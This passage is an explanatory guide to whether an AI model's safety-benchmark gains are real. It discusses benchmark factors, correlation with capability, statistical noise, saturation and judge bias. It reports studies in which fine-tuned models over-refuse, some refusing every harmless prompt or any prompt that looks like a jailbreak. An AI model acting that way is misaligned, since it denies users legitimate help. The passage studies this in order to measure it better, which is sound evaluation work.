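Developers usually report several safety benchmarks and sometimes average them. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked how many underlying traits eight of these benchmarks measure. They collected responses from 192 models to about 5,000 items and analyzed the 134 models with a valid score on every item. They used the two-parameter model to estimate each model's θ on each benchmark, giving a table of 134 models by 8 benchmarks. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations between the benchmarks.

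One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors group the benchmarks as follows:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a trained classifier |
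| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

The most useful result for judging a refusal gain is that models that refuse more of the harmful requests also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful and counts an answer as a pass. Models' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, but each correlates negatively with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Indiscriminate refusal is therefore a serious possible explanation for a gain on HarmBench alone.

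An average of the eight benchmarks would not be enough to judge the gain, because five of them reward refusing harmful requests and only OR-Bench-Hard is devoted to over-refusal. If fine-tuning raised each of those five scores by 10 points and lowered the OR-Bench-Hard score by 30, the average would still rise by 2.5 points. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators report each trait separately and justify the weights in any combined score.

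The interpretation of the other two factors is less certain. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both consist of harmful requests, yet Do-Not-Answer is grouped with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and AdvBench with a health benchmark. The grouping matches the scoring method better than the content. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the first group, and phrase matching scored both in the third. Some of the factors may therefore reflect the scorers rather than the models being tested. An evaluator could check this by rescoring all the responses with the same judge. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the factor names summaries of the statistical pattern, which further research would have to validate.

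Their statistical criteria also give different answers on whether there are two factors or three, and they say they cannot settle it. They reject a single factor both in their main analysis and in a second one that used individual items instead of benchmark-level estimates.

These results are compatible with Stewart and colleagues' finding that HarmBench mixes several traits. When the traits in a test are fairly strongly correlated, as those for direct and embedded requests are, the total score can still rank models in much the same order as another refusal test. But the total doesn't show what changed, because a 10-point rise may come from any of the traits.

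### Does the score follow general ability?

One possible explanation for M's gain was that M had become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for detecting benchmarks on which gains could be explained this way. The title is the paper's term for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering mathematics, common sense, exam questions and similar tasks. They rescaled each test so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. The capability score of model i is

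C_i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w₁₂z_i12

where z_ij is the model's rescaled score on test j and w_j is the weight of that test. This one number captured 71% of the variance in the 12 tests. A small Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.6, for example, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.9.

In the last step, they ranked the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that the order is the same, and −1 means that it is reversed. The results varied widely:

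| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives responses that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks written by people | It resists prompts designed to get round its refusals | −0.31 |
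| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer the user favours | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. By this standard, TruthfulQA was hardly distinguishable from another test of ability. More capable models, however, tended to be slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. An evaluator therefore has more reason to suspect that general ability explains a gain in truthfulness than that it explains a gain in refusal, although Ren and colleagues tested HarmBench with jailbreaks and not with its plain requests.

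Ren and colleagues interpret a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark mainly measures capability, but there are other possible explanations. The developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, so capability and safety scores would rise together without either causing the other. A safety property can also improve with ability. For example, a model that knows more facts may repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits its users whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve in this way, but argue that safety researchers should then work on problems that making models larger will not solve, and should not take credit for the improvement.

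A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation of about zero.

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and a correlation can change when the group of models changes, even if the benchmark stays the same. If every current model scored close to the maximum on TruthfulQA, its correlation with capability could largely disappear. The newer analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is consistent with a distinction between truthfulness and refusal, since the two factors are almost uncorrelated (0.01). But none of their eight benchmarks tests general ability, so their results do not show which safety scores correlate with ability today. A developer who relies on this argument should repeat Ren and colleagues' calculation with recent models.

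### Differences between models and changes within one

All the correlations above compare different models, whereas a score gain is a change in one model. What a benchmark mostly reflects can depend on whether it is used to compare models or to track one model during training.

Ren and colleagues give calibration as an example. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is often measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The score is the sum of calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, better Brier scores correlated strongly with accuracy (0.96), while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. They acknowledge that the Brier score may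 still work well for comparing ways to calibrate one model.

A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has a calibration error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The rest of its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a total of 0.20. If its developer trains it to report 80% confidence instead, the score falls to 0.16, and the whole improvement is due to calibration. A different model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has a score of 0.05, which is much better than the retrained model's score, although its calibration is worse.

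A high correlation with capability therefore does not prove that a gain within one model came from capability. Nor does a correlation of zero rule it out. In the following invented case, each unit of capability adds 10 points to a safety score because more capable models see through more disguised requests, and refusal training adds the rest:

| Model | Capability | Points from capability | Points from refusal training | Safety score |
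|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| D | 4 | 40 | 35 | 75 |

The correlation between capability and the safety score is exactly zero because the less capable models happened to receive more refusal training. But if further training raised model B's capability from 2 to 3 and changed nothing else, its safety score would rise from 65 to 75. Its developer would be wrong to cite the zero correlation as evidence that the gain had nothing to do with capability.

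The same caution applies to over-refusal. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, perhaps because some developers prefer stricter models than others do. This correlation is a good reason to test M on harmless requests before and after fine-tuning, but it cannot replace that test, because M's developer may have found a way to make M refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

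To find out whether general ability explains M's gain, the evaluator must also measure M's general ability before and after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues mention holding the model constant when comparing safety methods. This removes the differences between A, B, C and D, but fine-tuning can also change a model's abilities. If M's scores on general tests hardly changed, a broad increase in ability is an unlikely cause. Comparing M with a second copy of the original model, trained for just as long on data without safety content, would show how much of the gain comes from further training alone.

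General tests might miss the particular skill that matters, which for refusal is often recognising that a request is harmful. An evaluator could ask both versions of M to label the 400 prompts as harmful or harmless. Suppose the original version labels 300 as harmful and refuses 280 of those, the fine-tuned version labels 395 as harmful and refuses 368 of those, and neither refuses any prompt it labelled harmless. Both versions refuse about 93% of the requests they recognise as harmful, so the entire gain would come from better recognition. The labels are imperfect evidence, because a model may identify a harmful request when asked to and still overlook the harm when answering a user. If the labels are accurate, M does refuse harmful requests more reliably, but it has not become more inclined to refuse the requests it recognises as harmful.

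## Check that the gain exceeds noise and that the test has room to show it

M's gain may be due to chance. The score varies with the prompts and the responses, and it could also differ for a second copy of M trained on the same data in a different order. An evaluator should check that the gain is larger than these variations before looking for other explanations. When scores are near 100%, M may improve, but the benchmark has hardly any room left to show it.

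### Noise from items and responses

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of noise in a benchmark score. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might happen to be easier for the model. Prediction noise comes from the different responses a model gives to the same question. Their variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

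Suppose one model always refuses half of the 400 prompts and never refuses the rest, while a second model has a 50% chance of refusing each prompt. Both should score about 50%, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2.5 points. If an evaluator repeats the test on the same prompts, the first model scores exactly 50% every time, while the second model's score varies by a few points. The first score is no more precise, because all of its noise is data noise, which only new prompts would reveal.

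Developers can make responses more repeatable by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is, but this does not necessarily make the score more trustworthy. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found that prediction noise was lower at a temperature of 0.2 than at 0.8, but data noise was higher, so the total was about the same.

Which kind of noise matters depends on the claim. Data noise is irrelevant if the developer claims only that M refuses more of these 400 prompts, but if the claim is about harmful requests in general, the developer has to allow for both kinds of noise.

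### Comparing the same items before and after

Both versions of M answered the same prompts, so an evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt. This removes much of the data noise, because a set of prompts that happens to be easy is usually easy for both versions. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Pass after | Fail after |
|---|---|---|
| Pass before | 272 | 8 |
| Fail before | 96 | 24 |

The prompts that M passed both times or failed both times provide no evidence about which version is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 104. If fine-tuning had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, and about 52 would go each way. The test statistic is

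(gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (96 − 8)² / (96 + 8) ≈ 74.5

This statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time, the conventional limit for statistical significance. A value as large as 74.5 would occur by chance less than once in a trillion comparisons. The gain of 22 points has a standard error of 2.3 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17.5 to 26.5 points.

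Now suppose the developer trains M further and the score rises from 92% to 94%. M passes 18 prompts it previously failed and fails 10 it previously passed, so the statistic is (18 − 10)² / (18 + 10) ≈ 2.3, well below the threshold of 3.84. With so few changes, an evaluator can also calculate the probability exactly. In 28 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would occur about 18% of the time, so the rise is not distinguishable from chance.

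M may still have improved, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 4.6, but the test has too few prompts to show whether it did. If the true gain were 2 points and the same share of prompts changed, the developer would need about 1,400 prompts for an 80% chance of a significant result.

Wang calculated how much paired comparison helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of the problems, a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant if the evaluator ignores the pairing, and 8 points if the evaluator accounts for it. Also averaging several responses to each problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

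Developers often publish only total scores, which are not enough for McNemar's test. Wang's rule of thumb for such cases is that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n the number of items. For M at 92%, the rule gives 1.4 points, compared with 1.3 points from the 28 changed prompts. Wang checked the rule only on tests whose questions have correct answers, so it may be less accurate for refusals.

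McNemar's test assumes that the prompts are independent. If 10 of the 18 gained prompts were rewordings of one request, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. It also assumes that the developer did not choose this version of M for its score on these prompts. The test can only rule out luck, so the gain would still be highly significant if the fine-tuning data contained the benchmark's prompts.

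### Refusals that change from one response to the next

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models switch between refusing and helping with the same request. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each responded to 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. A seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

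Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. At a temperature of 1.0, the five responses received different labels for 13% to 24% of requests. At temperature 0, this still happened for 5% to 12%, partly because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable and partly because the judge sometimes gave identical responses different labels. Labels were especially unstable for requests for copyrighted text. For 89% of these requests, fewer than 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's 20 responses had the same label.

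Such changes affect the total less than these percentages suggest, because many of them cancel out. Suppose M has a 50% chance of refusing each of 80 prompts and always responds the same way to the other 320. Its score would typically vary by only 1.1 points between runs, but two runs of the unchanged model would differ on about 40 prompts, roughly 20 in each direction. An evaluator who sees that M lost 8 prompts after fine-tuning should therefore test the original version twice before concluding that training did damage.

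The simplest remedy is to collect several responses to each prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, Larsen found that a single response matched the majority label of five responses 90% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 95%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the five responses include the ones that Larsen compared with their majority.

With several responses, each prompt has a pass rate instead of a pass or a fail. The evaluator can subtract the old rate from the new one for each prompt, average the differences and divide by their standard error. The result is a z-score, which is conventionally significant above 1.96 or below −1.96. Wang used 500 programming tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same model. With one response per task, the z-score was 1.7. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

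An average pass rate can hide the risk that a user who keeps trying will get an answer. If M refuses a request 90% of the time and its responses are independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

### Repeating the training

McNemar's test compares two particular models, which is the right comparison if the developer wants to release this copy of M. A claim that the fine-tuning method makes models safer also requires evidence that the method works when repeated. The seed usually determines the order of the training examples, so training on the same data with different seeds can produce models that behave differently.

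Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary instructions and answers that contained no safety-related questions. They trained with five seeds on each of two datasets and saved every model after each of five passes through the data. They tested the models on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and recorded the share that each model fulfilled, so a lower score was safer.

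In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one training seed and 82% with another. Random variation in the responses contributed to this difference, but alone it would typically produce a range of no more than about 5 points among five models tested once each. The training seed therefore probably mattered too, although this 9-point range was the widest of many and may be unusually large by chance.

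Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models fulfil more requests on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. The Llama results at the two temperatures overlapped considerably, so a researcher who tested only one fine-tuned model might have found no effect or the opposite effect. If M's developer changed the temperature between the two tests, part of the gain could come from that change.

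The ordinary training data made the Llama and Mistral models less safe, so these figures don't show how much the results of safety fine-tuning vary. Wang's data suggest that the problem extends beyond safety tests. Pairs of models that differed only in their training seed showed significant differences more often than chance would predict on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, but less often than chance would predict on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

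Suppose M's developer repeats the fine-tuning with five seeds and gets scores of 88%, 90%, 91%, 92% and 94%. The smallest gain over the original 70% is 18 points, so the method clearly raises the score. But the standard deviation between runs is 2.2 points, so two single runs would typically differ by about 3 points. If a rival method scored 94% in its only run, the developer could not conclude that it was better than the method that produced 92%.

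### The saturation index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant. For example, the best models might all score 40% because they share a weakness, and a new kind of model could then pull ahead.

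Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. The first step is to estimate the standard error of the difference:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

Here m is the effective number of items. By default it is the square root of the actual number, n. The second step divides the difference by its standard error, and the third turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

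R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as their difference becomes large compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.01 up to 0.3 low, values from 0.7 up to 0.9 high, and values of 0.9 or more very high.

They chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost always have a low index. The choice matters a great deal. For a benchmark with 400 items, a top score of 94% and a fifth-best score of 92%, the calculation gives:

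| | Default (m = √n) | Full size (m = n) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 20 | 400 |
| Standard error of the difference | 8.1 points | 1.8 points |
| R | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| Saturation index | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Label | Very high | Low |

The default counts the 400 items as 20. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items instead, the ranking of their benchmarks stayed much the same (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same saturation label. On TruthfulQA, the top five models' scores span 6.7 points and the default index is 0.55, or moderate saturation. Counting all 817 questions makes the index practically zero.

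A low index does not guarantee that a benchmark separates the best models, either. By the usual convention, a difference is significant once R reaches 1.96, which corresponds to an index of only 0.02. In the example, R is 1.11 even with the full number of items, so this calculation does not reliably separate the first and fifth models despite the "low" label. The index is more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a given benchmark is still usable. An evaluator comparing two versions of M should use the paired test.

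### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the default index for 60 benchmarks. Saturation was very high for 14 of them and high for another 15. Most of the 60 benchmarks test abilities such as mathematics, programming and reading, and only a few, such as TruthfulQA, concern safety.

When the researchers considered several properties of the benchmarks together, age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Akhtar and colleagues favour the explanation that developers have had longer to optimise for older benchmarks, but older benchmarks may also saturate because people wrote them for weaker models. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because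 the formula gives a larger test a lower index for the same two unequal scores.

Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, although only 4 of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Asking for open-ended rather than multiple-choice answers did not noticeably help, nor did avoiding questions built from templates. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also newer. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which was the clearest sign of a benefit from design.

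Safety benchmarks can saturate too. Stewart and colleagues found that the 81 models on the HELM Safety leaderboard passed an average of 92% to 94% of the items in AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful prompts from XSTest, even under a strict scoring rule. Results on these three datasets varied too little for an item-by-item analysis, so most of the leaderboard's evidence about differences in refusal comes from HarmBench, which measures several traits together.

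Stewart and colleagues point out that a dataset can be saturated for this group of models and still measure weaker ones well. If M had started at 70% on one of these datasets, it would have had plenty of room to show its first improvement, but much less to show the next.

### How a ceiling hides improvement

In the two-parameter model, equal increases in the trait θ raise the score by less and less as the score approaches 100%. On an item with a = 1 and b = 0, raising θ from 0 to 1 increases the chance of passing from 50% to 73%, but raising θ from 3 to 4 increases it only from 95% to 98%.

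Log-odds can undo this compression. The log-odds of a pass rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which reverses the logistic function. If all items have the same difficulty and discrimination, equal rises in θ give equal rises in log-odds. M's first gain, from 70% to 92%, is a rise from 0.85 to 2.44 in log-odds. A second rise of the same size would add only 6 points to M's score, taking it to about 98%. The gain from 92% to 94% is a rise of only 0.31.

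Converting scores to log-odds adds no information. On a 400-prompt test, one more pass raises the log-odds by 0.03 at a score of 92% but by 0.29 at 99%, so luck on a single prompt can look like real progress. At 100%, the log-odds are infinite. If the prompts differ in difficulty, the scale is only approximate.

Harder prompts do add information. Suppose the developer writes 400 harder prompts with the same discrimination, and M passes half of them. An improvement that would raise its score on the old prompts from 92% to 94% would raise its score on the new ones from 50% to about 58%. The standard error of the difference also increases, from 1.8 to 3.5 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Even so, the difference grows from 1.1 to 2.2 standard errors, which is enough to be significant.

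A test can also be too hard, since prompts that every model fails are no more informative than prompts that every model passes. Wang notes that a single success can be convincing if the task is an important unsolved problem, but that a small test of very hard tasks usually still has to meet ordinary statistical standards. Similarly, one response with working instructions for a dangerous weapon could be enough to stop a release, whatever the average score. Harder prompts may also measure something different, such as M's ability to see through a disguised request.

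A developer does not always need a harder test. Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation neutral in itself, because scores near the ceiling of a valid benchmark can mean that models have mastered the task. Safety fine-tuning is supposed to bring the pass rate on blunt harmful requests close to 100%. Yet even if M passed all 400 prompts, its true failure rate on similar ones could be as high as 0.75%, using a 95% confidence limit. At 10,000 such requests a day, that would be up to 75 failures daily.

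## Check what the scoring counts as safe

M passes an item whenever the judge does not label its response harmful. It can pass by recognising a dangerous request and declining it, but also by refusing every request, writing nonsense, or giving harmful answers that the judge misses. The checks on noise cannot detect the last three, because each can produce a large, repeatable gain.

### Models that refuse whatever looks like a jailbreak

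In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, to resist jailbreaks. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, which disguises requests as role-play or hypothetical scenarios, and sampled 64 responses to each one from each model. Three judge models voted on whether each response was harmful. The researchers kept the prompts that had produced both harmful and harmless responses, about 2,400 per model, and paired each with one of the model's own harmless responses. They trained one version of each model on the half of these prompts that had most often produced harmful responses, and another version on a random half.

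On a separate set of WildJailbreak prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model originally gave harmful responses 11.5% of the time. After training, one version did so 2.1% of the time and the other 3.1%. On a benchmark of harmful requests, this would appear as a rise in the pass rate from 88.5% to about 97% or 98%.

The researchers also tested harmless prompts in the style of a jailbreak, such as a role-play that leads to an innocent question. The original model refused 20–22% of these, depending on the test set, and the trained versions refused 74–84%. Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts rose too, from 4.5% to 32–36%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, harmful responses fell from 20.1% to about 1%, while refusals of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts rose from 14–22% to 90–94%.

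Further training alone does not explain this. A control copy of the larger model, trained for just as long on ordinary harmless prompts, refused jailbreak-like harmless prompts only 8 to 10 points more often than the original. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

### Separating discrimination from readiness to refuse

Signal detection theory describes how an observer decides whether a signal is present when the evidence is uncertain. Applied to refusal, the theory assumes that each request gives the model some evidence of harm and that the model refuses when this evidence exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests usually give more evidence than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap.

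*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the two standard quantities. Discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two distributions of evidence in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then

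d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means it refuses more readily, whether or not the request is harmful.

Suppose all of M's passes are refusals, and the evaluator adds 400 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Before fine-tuning, M refused 10% of these. Its 92% refusal rate afterwards can then mean very different things:

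| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| After, if discrimination improved | 92% | 10% | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| After, if only the threshold moved | 92% | 34% | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| After, if discrimination got worse | 92% | 60% | 1.2 | −0.8 |

A developer can shift the threshold without fine-tuning by changing the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with system prompts that set eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification, at three levels of explicitness. Every model refused more readily under the prompts that prioritised refusal than under those that prioritised answering. The average c was 0.30 under the refusal prompts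 and 0.55 under the answering prompts.

The type of system prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. More explicit prompts made models more likely to refuse but did not reliably improve discrimination. If M's developer also tightened the system prompt between the two tests, the prompt alone could have produced part of the gain. The 13 models differed greatly in d′, which suggests that training can change discrimination even if instructions mostly do not. The researchers tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the estimates for those models are rough.

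### Adding harmless examples to the training data

Gupta and colleagues tried a remedy. They trained further versions in which the same harmful prompts alternated with an equal number of jailbreak-like harmless prompts, each paired with a helpful answer from the model itself. They do not report d′ or c, but their published rates allow rough estimates. With the midpoints of their ranges for the larger model, d′ falls from about 2.0 before training to about 1.1 after training on harmful prompts alone. The table gives the same calculation for each version, using the average refusal rate on the two sets of jailbreak-like harmless prompts:

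| Training prompts | Harmful responses to jailbreaks | Refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts | Estimated d′ | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 21% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 82% | 1.1 | −1.5 |
| Random half | 3.1% | 76% | 1.1 | −1.3 |
| Hardest half, plus harmless prompts | 5.1% | 50% | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Random half, plus harmless prompts | 7.9% | 35% | 1.8 | −0.5 |

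The harmless examples reversed much of the damage but only part of the improvement on jailbreaks. Still, by these estimates, no trained version separates harmful from harmless prompts better than the original model.

One of the two assumptions behind these estimates is that every response to a jailbreak that the judges did not call harmful was a refusal. If the original model often gave a harmless answer instead, its true refusal rate was below 88.5%, so its d′ was below 2.0 and the decline was smaller.

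The other assumption is that the evidence of harm varies equally among harmful and harmless prompts. If it varies about twice as much among the harmful ones, all five versions lie close to a single curve. In that case, training changed only the threshold, and discrimination neither worsened nor improved. Both models also come from the Llama family, so other models may respond differently to the same training.

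A lower threshold for refusing can still be worthwhile. A developer whose service faces many determined attackers and few role-players might accept refusing 35% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks in exchange for fewer harmful answers. The developer should report the change as a stricter policy, because the evidence does not show that the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

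### Which harmless prompts to use

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse every prompt it is tested on, including harmless ones. In *Safety Offset Learning*, a study of how harmless training data can weaken refusals, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, as a control, to refuse 1,000 harmless instructions. One copy learned a single fixed refusal sentence and the other learned 154 different refusals. Both then refused all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The first copy also refused all 200 ordinary harmless instructions, giving the same sentence in reply to all 720 prompts. The second copy refused 66.5% of the harmless instructions, compared with 3% for the original model.

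Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether this training would preserve safety. They did not conclude from the perfect scores that it had, because the benchmark could not distinguish a model that refuses only harmful requests from one that refuses everything. The training was extreme, and few developers would release either model. But judged on AdvBench alone, both would have ranked above the original, which already refused about 99% of the benchmark's requests.

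The signal detection formulas also need a correction at extreme refusal rates, since z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual correction, which Gupta and Tanwisuth apply, adds half a refusal to each count and one prompt to each total. For the copy that refused everything, it gives a d′ of about 0.3 instead of 0 because there were more harmful prompts than harmless ones. Evaluators should use equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and also check the raw refusal rates.

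Ordinary questions may be too easy to reveal milder over-refusal. In Gupta, Shah and Zhang's experiment, adding harmless examples reduced refusals of ordinary prompts to 14–17%, but the same models still refused 30–51% of the jailbreak-like ones. Older over-refusal tests have the same weakness. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) screened test sets and found that recent models refused only 0.4–2.8% of XSTest prompts, but 15–45% of prompts from the newer FalseReject. Harmless prompts should therefore resemble the harmful ones in topic, length and style.

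The evaluator should also check whether the model itself is refusing, because some developers place a separate classifier in front of the model to block requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while the model refused another 6.2%. If M's developer added such a filter at the same time as the fine-tuning, users might be safer, but the gain would not show that training changed the model.

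### Incoherent responses

A model can lose the ability to answer harmful requests as part of a broader loss of ability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that judge models are unreliable on the responses such models give. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary tasks, including school mathematics, multiple-choice science questions and yes-or-no questions about short passages. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful prompts from four test sets. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each response was harmful, and the SORRY-Bench judge decided whether it complied with the request.

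Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions began to answer everything in that format. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard rated the reply unsafe. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on multiple-choice questions often replied to harmful prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard also rated many of these replies unsafe. The version that scored highest on the multiple-choice task had a harmfulness rate of 49%, compared with 27% for the original model. A single letter doesn't help anyone commit a crime, so this rise does not show that the model had become more dangerous.

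The training data had nothing to do with safety, so the experiment does not show how often safety fine-tuning makes a model incoherent. The scoring problem still applies to safety fine-tuning, though, and it can work in the opposite direction, because whether damage to a model raises or lowers its safety score depends on the judge. The instructions for the SORRY-Bench judge count a response as compliant only if it directly helps with the request, so a model that wrote only nonsense should get a perfect refusal score.

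Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They calculated it with GPT-2, an older model, and harmfulness rates tended to rise with perplexity. But perplexity would not catch a model that repeats one fluent refusal sentence. Counting distinct responses would, since Wang and colleagues' original model gave 105 to the AdvBench prompts and the collapsed copy gave one.

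Another approach is to have the judge score coherence separately. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a judge to rate each response from 0 to 100 on both alignment and coherence. A response counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. This rule prevents incoherent text from raising the rate of misbehaviour, but on a refusal benchmark it would count that text as safe.

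Incoherent responses are better scored in a category of their own. Suppose all 280 of M's passes before fine-tuning were sensible, but 40 of its 368 passes afterward were nonsense, leaving 328 sensible ones. The gain in sensible, safe responses is then 48 prompts, or 12 points instead of 22. Excluding the nonsense from the total would hide the problem, because M would pass 328 of the remaining 360 prompts, or 91%.

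### Judges differ in severity and change over time

The simplest judges search for phrases such as "I can't help". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compared this method with judgements of whole responses and found errors in both directions. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers, so phrase matching gave it a refusal rate of 32.8% when the judged rate was 20.9%. Claude Opus 5 refuses in a more conversational way, so phrase matching gave it 7.0% when the judged rate was 11.5%. If fine-tuning changes how M phrases its refusals, a phrase matcher could record a gain or loss even if M refuses just as often.

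Language models used as judges are also sensitive to style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding an apology to a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. This is a particular worry after safety fine-tuning, which often teaches models to apologise.

Judges that rank responses in much the same order can still apply different standards. Educational testers call a rater severe if the rater gives systematically lower marks than others for the same work. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. The average marks of the most severe and most lenient judges differed by 219 points, yet every judge's marks correlated with human marks to a similar degree, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation does not measure severity, because it stays the same if a judge takes 100 points off every essay.

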